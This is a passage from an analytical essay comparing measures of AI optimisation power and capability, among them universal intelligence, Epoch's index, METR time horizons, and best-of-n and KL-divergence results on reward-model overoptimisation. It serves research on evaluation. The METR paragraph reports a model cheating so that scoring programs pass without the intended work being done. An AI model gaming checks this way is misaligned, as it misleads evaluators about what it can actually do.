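A system can score highly on this measure but have little power. An agent that always chooses correctly between turning a lamp on and off scores 1 bit, the same as one that always chooses correctly between opening and closing a dam's floodgates, although the second agent controls far more. A novice chess player who badly wants to win but can hardly tell good moves from bad ones scores close to zero.

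Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the measure confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. Both score zero by MacDermott's result, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is then also the highest possible score, so it can't show that the first mouse has no goal. This criticism is fair if the score is supposed to reveal what a system wants, but weaker if the score measures evidence of a goal, since neither mouse's behaviour provides any.

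Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues for measuring a language model's goal-directedness separately from its abilities. Everitt's team first estimates an agent's abilities in controlled tasks, then calculates the best that an agent with those abilities could do, and compares this with its actual behaviour. Suppose one repair agent could fix 72% of faults but fixes only 54%, while another could fix 40% and does. The first achieves three quarters of what it could and the second all of it, so the second is more goal-directed even though it fixes fewer faults. A high score on such a test means that a system uses the abilities it has, however limited they are.

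Xu and Rivera look inside the system instead. They train classifiers on the internal activity of networks trained with sparse or dense feedback, and treat sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this doesn't settle which goal a system has. A tennis player trying to win and one trying to win by a certain margin may behave, and perhaps be organised internally, in much the same way. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because it describes how well a formal model fits a system. The wider goal regions in CliffWorld support their point about precise goals. But two evaluators who agree on the grid, the options and the targets will get the same ranking of policies there, so the conclusion is mainly an objection to comparing scores from different formal models.

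The models also assume a single agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese and each reacts to the other, an analyst has to work out what each expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This problem doesn't arise for a chess engine that plays a fixed opponent, because the opponent can be treated as part of the environment, but it does arise if the engine's opponents study its games.

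### Ranking systems without a common unit

Some comparisons need no exchange rate between utilities. A *gain* over the default has a true zero, even though utility itself does not. If the repair agent raises its expected utility by 0.3 and the chess engine lowers its own by 5, the agent gained more whatever the units, because multiplying by a positive constant cannot turn a loss into a gain. In List's terms, multiplying each individual's number by a different positive constant preserves its sign but not the ratios between individuals.

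This leaves unranked any two systems that both improve on their defaults. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only the extremes, where people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all. In intermediate cases, one may know roughly how the units compare. Suppose everyone agrees that a repaired fault is worth between half a won game and four. An engine that gains 40 wins per 100 games and an agent that gains 30 repairs per 100 faults remain unranked, because the repairs could be worth anything from 15 to 120 wins. An agent that gains 90 repairs ranks above the engine, because 90 repairs are worth at least 45 wins. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided. Narrowing the agreed limits allows more pairs to be ranked.

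One can also compare systems by the outcomes they can bring about. If one system can produce every distribution of outcomes that another can, and more, it can do at least as well for any utility function. A repair agent with network access has this advantage over the same agent without it, provided it can choose not to use the network. This ranks systems only by what they can achieve, so an agent with more options may still achieve less than one with fewer if it chooses badly.

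Systems that can accept different objectives can also be compared on each objective separately. If one language model wins 70% of its chess games and repairs 50% of faults, and another wins 60% and repairs 40% under the same conditions, the first is stronger at both, so we can rank it higher without deciding how many repairs a win is worth. We can't rank a third model that wins 80% and repairs 30% against either of them this way, because it is better at chess but worse at repairs.

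## Averaging performance over many tasks

Averaging can rank systems that a task-by-task comparison leaves unranked. For example, one language model might win 80% of its chess games but repair only 30% of faults, while another wins 70% and repairs 50%. With equal weights, the first model scores 55 and the second 60. If chess counts for three quarters of the total, the order reverses, with the first scoring 67.5 and the second 65. The ranking therefore depends on which tasks and weights someone chooses.

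A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* objects that the tail-probability measure scores performance on one problem at a time, whereas "optimisation power" suggests a more general ability. Another recalls a suggestion to define optimisation power as the capacity to achieve narrow goals across a standard set of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007) propose such a set in *Universal Intelligence*. Muehlhauser and Salamon later applied the phrase "optimisation power" to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

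### Every computable environment at once

An environment receives the agent's actions one at a time and returns an observation and a reward after each. The agent isn't told the rules and has to learn from the rewards what to do. One of Legg and Hutter's environments offers two actions, up and down. The available reward halves every round, and the agent gets it only if its action differs from its previous one. An agent that always alternates collects all the available reward, while one that acts at random collects half of it on average.

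The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is a weighted sum over environments *μ*:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million. The sum includes every environment that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The weights add to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

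There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. Agents that reason this way do better on average when simpler environments have more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

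The limit on total reward avoids having to choose how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another earns 0.2 per round for 80 rounds as it explores and 1.0 from then on. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Discounting later rewards would allow a comparison, but the discount rate would be arbitrary. Legg and Hutter instead require the total reward in each environment to be finite, so that its rewards already reflect how much early success matters.

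This limit also sets the unit of value by stipulation. A total reward of 1 counts equally in every environment, apart from the simplicity weight, so the measure doesn't need to convert the value of winning a game into the value of repairing a fault. The rule resembles dividing each utility function by the difference between its best and worst outcomes, but it doesn't rescale every environment to the full range. For example, chess with a reward of 1 for a win and chess with a reward of 0.01 are different environments, and the sum includes both. The environment also sets the objective, so an agent's score depends on the rewards it receives, whatever goal it had before the test.

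The measure has no default distribution. Some environments give the full reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing scores more than zero.

Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complicated environment and fails in practically all others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The low score is reasonable for a measure of general intelligence, but it does not reflect how strongly Deep Blue pushes a chess game towards a win, which the tail-probability measure is meant to capture.

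### How the weights determine the ranking

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) questions giving simpler environments more weight. Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, but here the programs are questions. Longer ones are harder, so they should arguably count for more. Hibbard concedes that if there are infinitely many environments and their total weight is finite, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero as complexity increases.

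Hibbard therefore examines a version with a finite number of environments. Each is a machine with a finite number of states, and its current state and the agent's action together determine the reward, the observation and the next state. All machines with the same number of states have the same weight, and no machine returns to an earlier state. He proves that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, the best learning algorithm and an agent that chooses its actions at random both score ½.

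The proof pairs each machine that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state with another that is identical except that it gives 0 there. The two behave identically until the agent reaches that state, so the agent can't tell from its experience which one it faces. It also never returns to that state, so it can't use what it learns there.

This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems. Legg and Hutter had already replied to critics that such theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight environments equally. Their reply is correct, but Hibbard's result shows how much the usefulness of a measure depends on its weights. He concludes that a useful measure must favour environments whose past helps predict their future.

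The weights depend on the reference machine, the computer for which the programs are written. Switching to another machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Legg and Hutter conclude that the choice matters little, but the complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

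Hibbard shows that any environment can be favoured by the choice of machine. On the machine he constructs, the one-digit program "1" runs the chosen environment, while every other environment needs a program that starts with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of ½, and the total weight of the others can be made as small as one wishes. Suppose the chosen environment is chess and the others have a total weight below 0.001. If Deep Blue can expect a reward of 0.9 at chess and the table-keeping program 0.1, they score about 0.45 and 0.05, which reverses Legg and Hutter's ranking.

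Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove more general results of this kind about AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI weights environments by simplicity when it plans, and it gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same reference machine as it does. If the two machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. The construction makes AIXI expect an environment that behaves normally as long as AIXI follows a certain policy, but never gives any reward again once AIXI deviates. AIXI then sticks to the policy, however bad, unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

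Conversely, any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, scores almost the maximum for some choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective", although Hutter helped invent it.

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the machine and some standard computer can each easily simulate the other would limit the distortion, but choosing the standard computer raises the same problem.

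### Sampling environments at random

How much this matters for ordinary agents and a reasonable machine is an empirical question. Universal intelligence, like Kosoy's scores for policies, can't be computed exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore estimate it by sampling. They generate random programs in a minimal programming language called BF, let an agent interact with each program, and average the rewards. Short programs come up more often, so the sampling already gives them more weight. They call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

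Rewards range from −100 to +100, and a random bit determines whether a program's rewards have their signs reversed. Any agent that ignores its rewards therefore has an AIQ of zero, because its gains in one version of a program cancel its losses in the other. This includes an agent that acts at random, which gives AIQ a more sensible starting point than universal intelligence has. It would also include a chess engine that only plays chess.

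Legg and Veness tested six agents. The simplest acted at random, and the next kept track of the average reward for each action but ignored its observations. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning how valuable each action is in each situation. The last, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by building a model of its environment and planning ahead. Over 100,000 rounds per program, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected, with MC-AIXI at the top. But the ranking depended on the length of the test, even with a fixed reference machine. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others, apparently because its complex model takes longer to learn, while the other agents kept their order.

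The results were similar when the researchers changed the number of symbols the programs could use or the order in which observations and rewards appeared. This is some evidence that the extreme cases of Hibbard and of Leike and Hutter don't arise by accident. But these are small changes to one machine, and Legg and Veness count it as a single data point. AIQ measures how well an algorithm learns to exploit small random programs from scratch, so it is unclear what a score implies about repairing software.

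### One score from many benchmarks

Evaluators of language models usually choose their tasks more pragmatically. They use benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with agreed scoring rules. A simple average of benchmark scores is often misleading, because different models have been tested on different benchmarks, and most benchmarks soon become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Epoch AI, a research organisation, designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to overcome both problems.

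Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. It assumes that each model has a single capability *C* and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above that should score 73% and a model one unit below should score 27%. The capabilities are "latent", meaning that nobody observes them directly, so a computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI has since increased the number of benchmarks to 41. The method can compare two models that haven't taken the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks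 they did take.

The formula doesn't fix a unit or a zero. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets two values by convention, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. The result is an interval scale, like Celsius. On its September 2026 page about GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most advanced released model, Epoch gives the model a score of 167. Its 17-point lead over GPT-5 is 85% of GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that ratio would be the same with any other two anchors. The 11% difference between 167 and 150 has no meaning, because it depends on where the zero is set.

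Even the ratios of differences depend on the shape of the assumed curve. Epoch suggests that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But a different curve could stretch one part of the scale relative to another and still put the models in the same order, so the equal steps are partly a product of the formula.

The index also depends on how the same results are divided into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves practically doubles its weight, even though the models have answered the same questions. Adding benchmarks can also change the score of a model that nobody has retested.

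An index value means little until it is translated back into performance on particular tasks. According to Epoch AI, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index value of about 142 scored 78% on a set of practice problems for a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder collection. Epoch also warns that highly specialised models may get a low index despite being very capable in their own field, as Deep Blue does on Legg and Hutter's measure.

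### Hours of human work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take a programmer two hours, its time horizon is two hours, even if it finishes them in five minutes.

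Hours have a true zero, so we can meaningfully say that one model's horizon is twice another's, but that doesn't necessarily make the model twice as capable. A task can take a person twice as long because it involves more typing. Using human working time as a common measure of difficulty also brings back Yudkowsky's worry about judging machines by what people find easy, since what is hard for people may be easy for a machine.

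The two scales rank models in largely the same order. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. If this held exactly and a model with an index of 130 had a horizon of one hour, models at 140 and 150 would have horizons of 4 and 16 hours. The two steps are equal on the index, but in hours the second is four times the first, so whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends on the scale.

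The horizon also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A successful cheat satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended work, so the same behaviour gives very different horizons depending on which of these the preference ordering favours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR had already called any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so at least the two higher figures deserve little trust.

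Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that the boundary of the system matters just as much. As with the electrician's switch, the evaluator has to decide which equipment belongs to the system and which to its surroundings. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the information the model keeps in view. The foundation sensibly uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, but someone deciding whether to use Astra with OpenAI's software would want to know the higher one.

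### One dimension or several

A single index can describe models fully only if their abilities rise and fall together. To test this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmark scores with the formula's predictions. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. The errors differed systematically by developer. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

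Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), which Ho and colleagues discuss, reached a similar conclusion from almost the same data. Burnham used principal components analysis, which looks for the few independent patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of scores, and found that two were enough. The first was close to Epoch's general capability, and the second distinguished models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

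The data cover several years of rapid progress, and a recent model usually beats a much older one at almost everything. We would therefore expect a strong first component even if the abilities had nothing in common except that developers improved them all at the same time. Specialities probably matter more when someone is choosing between two models released in the same month.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that structural and predictive tests of validity disagree about benchmarks of economically useful work. Structural tests examine how scores on different benchmarks vary together, and predictive tests examine how well scores forecast something else. A good fit to one factor is therefore not enough to show that a benchmark measures what it should.

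A rough general index is good enough for some purposes. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, measures the gaps between models on Epoch's index. It also checked two effects using a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis, which was possible for 55% of the 18,574 papers, and both effects kept the same direction. This supports using such indices to judge which group of models is ahead, but not by exactly how much.

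### Capability on chosen tasks

All these numbers measure capability on tasks that people chose. We can use them to judge which of two language models is generally stronger, but not to compare the chess engine with the repair agent. The engine can't take most of the benchmarks, so it can't be placed on Epoch's scale, and the repair agent could be tested only on software. The general factor describes a population of similarly built language models, and other kinds of systems may not fit it.

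Benchmark scores also don't show how much difference a system makes. Guessing on a multiple-choice benchmark with four options gives an average score of 25%, but Epoch's basic formula runs from 0% to 100% and doesn't adjust for this. A score doesn't reflect what would happen if nobody used the model, or how much anyone values a correct answer. A model can raise its index by solving problems that a simple script would have solved anyway.

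Developers may also train their models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others, so its index may overstate how close these models are to the leading ones.

Finally, the scores depend on resources that the index doesn't record. Legg and Veness found that MC-AIXI's AIQ rose consistently when it ran more simulations before each action. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark results often depend heavily on how much computation a model uses to answer, and that their capability scores leave out the model's speed and price. Two models with the same index could therefore differ greatly in how much searching they needed to reach it.

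## Search effort and distance from a starting model

In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, a critic objects that the tail-probability measure gives the top rating to exhaustive search, a "brain-dead algorithm" that always reaches the highest possible score given enough time.

A defender of the measure replies that it scores the outcome a system achieves, and exhaustive search achieves nothing if it runs out of time. An AI system that will be destroyed in a year unless it produces something scores zero if it searches exhaustively. The critic answers that somebody then has to specify the time limit, because ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it get different scores. The defender agrees, and applies the score to a whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply. The definition fails only if it is used to score an algorithm in the abstract.

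The program in the example runs with only one of 1,048,576 configuration entries. A repair agent that tries one entry per second finds the right one within 13 days and scores 20 bits. With a deadline of one hour, it tries 3,600 entries, succeeds in about one run in 300, and averages 0.07 bits. With a thousand computers in parallel, it finishes in under 18 minutes and scores 20 bits again. The defender's reply therefore works, but two algorithms can be compared only on the same hardware with the same deadline, and a different deadline may reverse their ranking.

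In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky calls a program that plays provably correct checkers from the opening position "the maximally powerful (if not maximally efficient) optimizer" for that game. A later commenter calls the result "power" and the work "effort" or "pressure", and suggests measuring the work as the number of rounds multiplied by the resources each round uses. Another would also count how many trials must run in sequence, since trials that can run in parallel take less time.

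### Subtraction and satisfiability

Two tasks can be equally hard to solve by luck but differ greatly in difficulty by any other method. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compares subtraction with Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. For example, "(A or B) and not A" is true only if A is false and B is true.

Suppose one task is to find the 200-digit binary number that gives a required sum when added to a known number. A second is to find the one combination of true/false values for 200 variables that makes a formula true. A random guess has a 1 in 2^200 chance of succeeding at either task, so either solution scores 200 bits. But subtraction solves the first task in a few hundred elementary steps, whereas nobody knows a method that quickly solves every formula of the second kind, and trying all the combinations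 could take about 10^60 checks. The commenter concludes that a definition is not very useful if it rates a desk calculator as highly as a machine that solves all such formulas.

The two machines tie only because each is tested on a different task. If both are tested on both tasks, the calculator scores zero on the formula, but the other machine can also subtract, because a subtraction can be written as a logical formula. The other machine therefore ranks above the calculator, even though each scored 200 bits on its own task.

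### Sixteen draws

Even for a simple process, measures of effort, distance and result give different numbers. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers to a question, a scoring program rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated answer. Suppose *n* is 16 and no two answers ever get the same rating.

One can measure the effort by the number of draws. The base-2 logarithm of 16 is 4, so this gives 4 bits.

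A second measure is the KL divergence of the selected answers from the model's ordinary ones. Let *u* be the share of ordinary answers that a given answer beats. For a single draw, every value of *u* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of *n* draws falls below *u* only if all *n* draws do, which has a probability of *u*ⁿ. An answer at level *u* is therefore *n* × *u*^(*n*−1) times as likely after selection as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers gives

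KL divergence = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats

One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the best of 16 is 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits, from the base model.

The third measure is the average tail-probability score. The default chance of doing at least as well as an answer at level *u* is 1 − *u*, and for the best of *n* draws the average of −ln(1 − *u*) is

average score = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* nats

For 16 draws, this sum (a harmonic number) is 3.38 nats, or 4.88 bits. When outcomes are finely graded, an idle system scores 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, the same as a single unselected draw. Subtracting this leaves 3.43 bits.

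The reasons for the disagreement are easier to see if the scoring program can also choose badly:

| Answer kept out of 16 | Number of draws | KL divergence | Average tail-probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best | 4 bits | 2.65 bits | 4.88 bits |
| One at random | 4 bits | 0 bits | 1.44 bits |
| The worst | 4 bits | 2.65 bits | 0.09 bits |

The number of draws measures search effort, regardless of how the program uses the answers. KL divergence measures distance from the starting model, and it is the same whether the program picks the best answers or the worst. Of the three measures, only the tail-probability score depends on whether the answers got better.

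The exact figures depend on how a system selects its answers. A system that always returned a random answer from the top sixteenth would be exactly 4 bits from the base model. It would average 5.44 bits on the tail-probability measure, 4 for reaching the top sixteenth and 1.44 for its position within it. The best of 16 draws scores lower on both measures because it misses the top sixteenth 36% of the time. The divergence also depends on the order of the distributions. With the default distribution first, as in Garrabrant's measure, it is 17.6 bits for the best of 16, because the base model often gives poor answers that selecting the best of 16 almost never returns.

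The gaps between the three measures in the table become nearly constant as *n* grows. For the best of 1,000 draws, the measures are 9.97, 8.52 and 10.80 bits, and each further doubling of *n* adds almost exactly one bit to all three. For best-of-*n* sampling with finely graded answers, the choice of measure therefore hardly matters, as long as one doesn't mix them.

The agreement disappears when there are few possible answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for KL divergence, which many researchers had treated as always exact, is only an upper limit. In their example, a model gives one of two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The best of 16 draws is almost always the better answer, but the divergence can't exceed 1 bit, however many draws are made. The tail-probability score also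 stays below 1 bit, while the measure based on the number of draws is still 4 bits. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice, as with long texts.

### Reward and distance in practice

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that highly rated answers become more likely, while best-of-*n* sampling leaves the model unchanged. If KL divergence were a general measure of optimisation, equal divergences should mean equal amounts of optimisation, whichever method was used. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models from 2020.

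Developers usually rate answers with a reward model, a network they train to predict which of two answers people prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so optimising hard for its ratings can make answers worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its ratings, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for the proxy reward with each method and tracked the gold reward.

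The gold reward first rose and then fell under both methods. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-*n*: gold reward = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* differ between the methods. Roughly, *α* describes how fast the reward rises at first, and *β* how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, for example, best-of-*n* would reach its highest gold reward at a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws, and the gold reward would fall back to its starting value at 25 nats. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

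Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to raise the gold reward and to over-optimise. Best-of-*n* searches close to the initial model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model that the last step produced, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The paper concludes that KL divergence gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

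Some changes to a model increase its divergence from the initial model without affecting the reward. Suppose the initial model begins one answer in 1,024 with "Certainly", and after training it begins every answer that way. This change alone adds 10 bits to the divergence, even if the answers are no better.

When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. This seems reasonable, because both methods try to increase the proxy reward. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy reward at first to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. The proxy reward is also a poor common unit, because its zero is arbitrary and the researchers had to shift and rescale the reward models' ratings before comparing them.

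Gao and colleagues also use "optimization power" for something that is split between real quality and error. If the proxy reward is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed, this power is split in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, when the proxy reward rises by two points, the gold reward rises by one on average. The gold reward would never fall under this model, so the observed fall must have another cause. They mainly suspect that strong optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy that has learned that longer answers tend to be better may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

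### What a given distance allows

Newer experiments confirm some of these results with other models and methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports, citing earlier studies, that best-of-*n* often has a higher win rate than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the same divergence.

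Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, help to explain why. They prove that if gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, and the initial model chooses answers without regard to reward, then

gain in gold reward ≤ *σ*√(2 × KL divergence in nats)

The best of 16 draws has a divergence of 1.84 nats, so the limit is 1.92 standard deviations. If the scoring program rates answers by their gold reward, the average gain is 1.77 standard deviations, or 92% of the limit. A model that has only learned to say "Certainly" also diverges from its starting model, but it gains nothing. In this setting, KL divergence therefore gives only an upper limit on a system's gain.

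The amount of training data sets a second limit on the gain. If a proxy has learned from *M* comparisons, the gain grows at most roughly with the square root of log *M*, however large the divergence. Aouad and colleagues tested this rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a range over which the rule raises the limit by only about 40%. When the preferences had no noise, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold reward. A plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

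The rule held both for best-of-*n* and for exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. Tilting is an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and the researchers calculated its results from answers the initial model had already produced, rather than training a model by reinforcement learning. Their results therefore don't contradict Gao's finding that actual training uses KL divergence less efficiently.

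### How many draws training is worth

One can also compare the methods directly by counting how many draws from the base model are as good as one draw from the trained model. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) calls this number the exchange rate and measures it between Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, and a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The test used 398 prompts that asked for particular objects, colours, numbers or positions.

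With a perfect picker, which finds a correct image whenever there is one, the exchange rate was about 7.5, or 2.9 bits on the scale that counts draws. This is an average over two very different groups of prompts. For the four fifths of prompts that didn't ask for a position, about 4 draws were enough, or 2 bits. For the rest, such as prompts for one object to the left of another, even 32 draws were not enough, so training was worth more than 5 bits.

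The exchange rate also depends on who picks the image and who judges it. When an ordinary vision-language model picked the best of 16 images, two automatic judges both approved its pick 9.3 percentage points less often than they both approved a single image from the trained model. Human judges found a smaller gap, 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another.

For a few prompts, repeatedly sampling the base model cannot practically replace training. In 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model never solved, and the base model solved 3 that the trained model never solved. After 1,024 attempts, the base model had solved half of the 20. Bhatnagar concludes that training mostly makes rare successes frequent.

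Drawing more answers can reverse the ranking of a trained model and its base model. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses the problem that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards can make best-of-*n* results worse when *n* is large. The trained model may then be better than the base model when the user takes one answer, but worse when the user takes the best of many.

The comparison of effort also depends on the number of prompts. Generating 16 images takes about 16 times as much computation as generating one, but training takes computation before the model is used. Bhatnagar estimates that a model trained for 1,000 hours on a graphics processor takes less total computation than best-of-16 only after about 134,000 prompts.

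### Large rewards close to the base model

The limit on the gain for a given KL divergence assumes normally distributed rewards. It can fail completely if the rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a model can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the base model.

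Their construction makes extremely high rewards slightly more common. Suppose the base model's answers have a proxy reward above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, for any *t* greater than 1. A new model gives such answers with probability 10/*t* and otherwise behaves like the base model. When *t* is 1,000, one in 100 of the new model's answers has a reward above *t*. The average proxy reward rises by about 15, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.22 bits. When *t* is one million, only one answer in 100,000 has a reward above *t*. The average again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0004 bits.

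If these extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, the answers that earn them may not be good. The new model behaves like the old one in 99.999% of cases, so the true quality of its answers hardly changes, as long as true quality doesn't also have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart".

This construction doesn't work with light tails. If the probability of a reward above *t* halves with each additional point, it still raises the average by about 10 points but requires about 10 bits of divergence, whether *t* is 1,000 or one million. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails, a limit on the divergence always limits the average reward. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

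Heavy-tailed errors are also a problem for optimisation that accepts any answer whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to the base model's level, because nearly all the accepted answers owe their high rewards to errors. *Whether or Where?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in simulations of best-of-*n*. True reward kept rising up to 512 draws when errors were normally distributed, but rose and then fell when they had the heaviest tails.

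The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found their ratings broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the reward models rated unusually highly. A language model that produced the highest-rated text they found in 1% of its answers would have gained only 0.026 points of reward while moving 13.35 nats from the starting model, whereas a heavy tail would allow a large gain over a small distance. But they warn that future reward models could have heavier tails, and that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence. It finds that dependence makes no essential difference when both quality and error have light tails, but gives an example with heavy-tailed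 errors in which over-optimisation still occurs.

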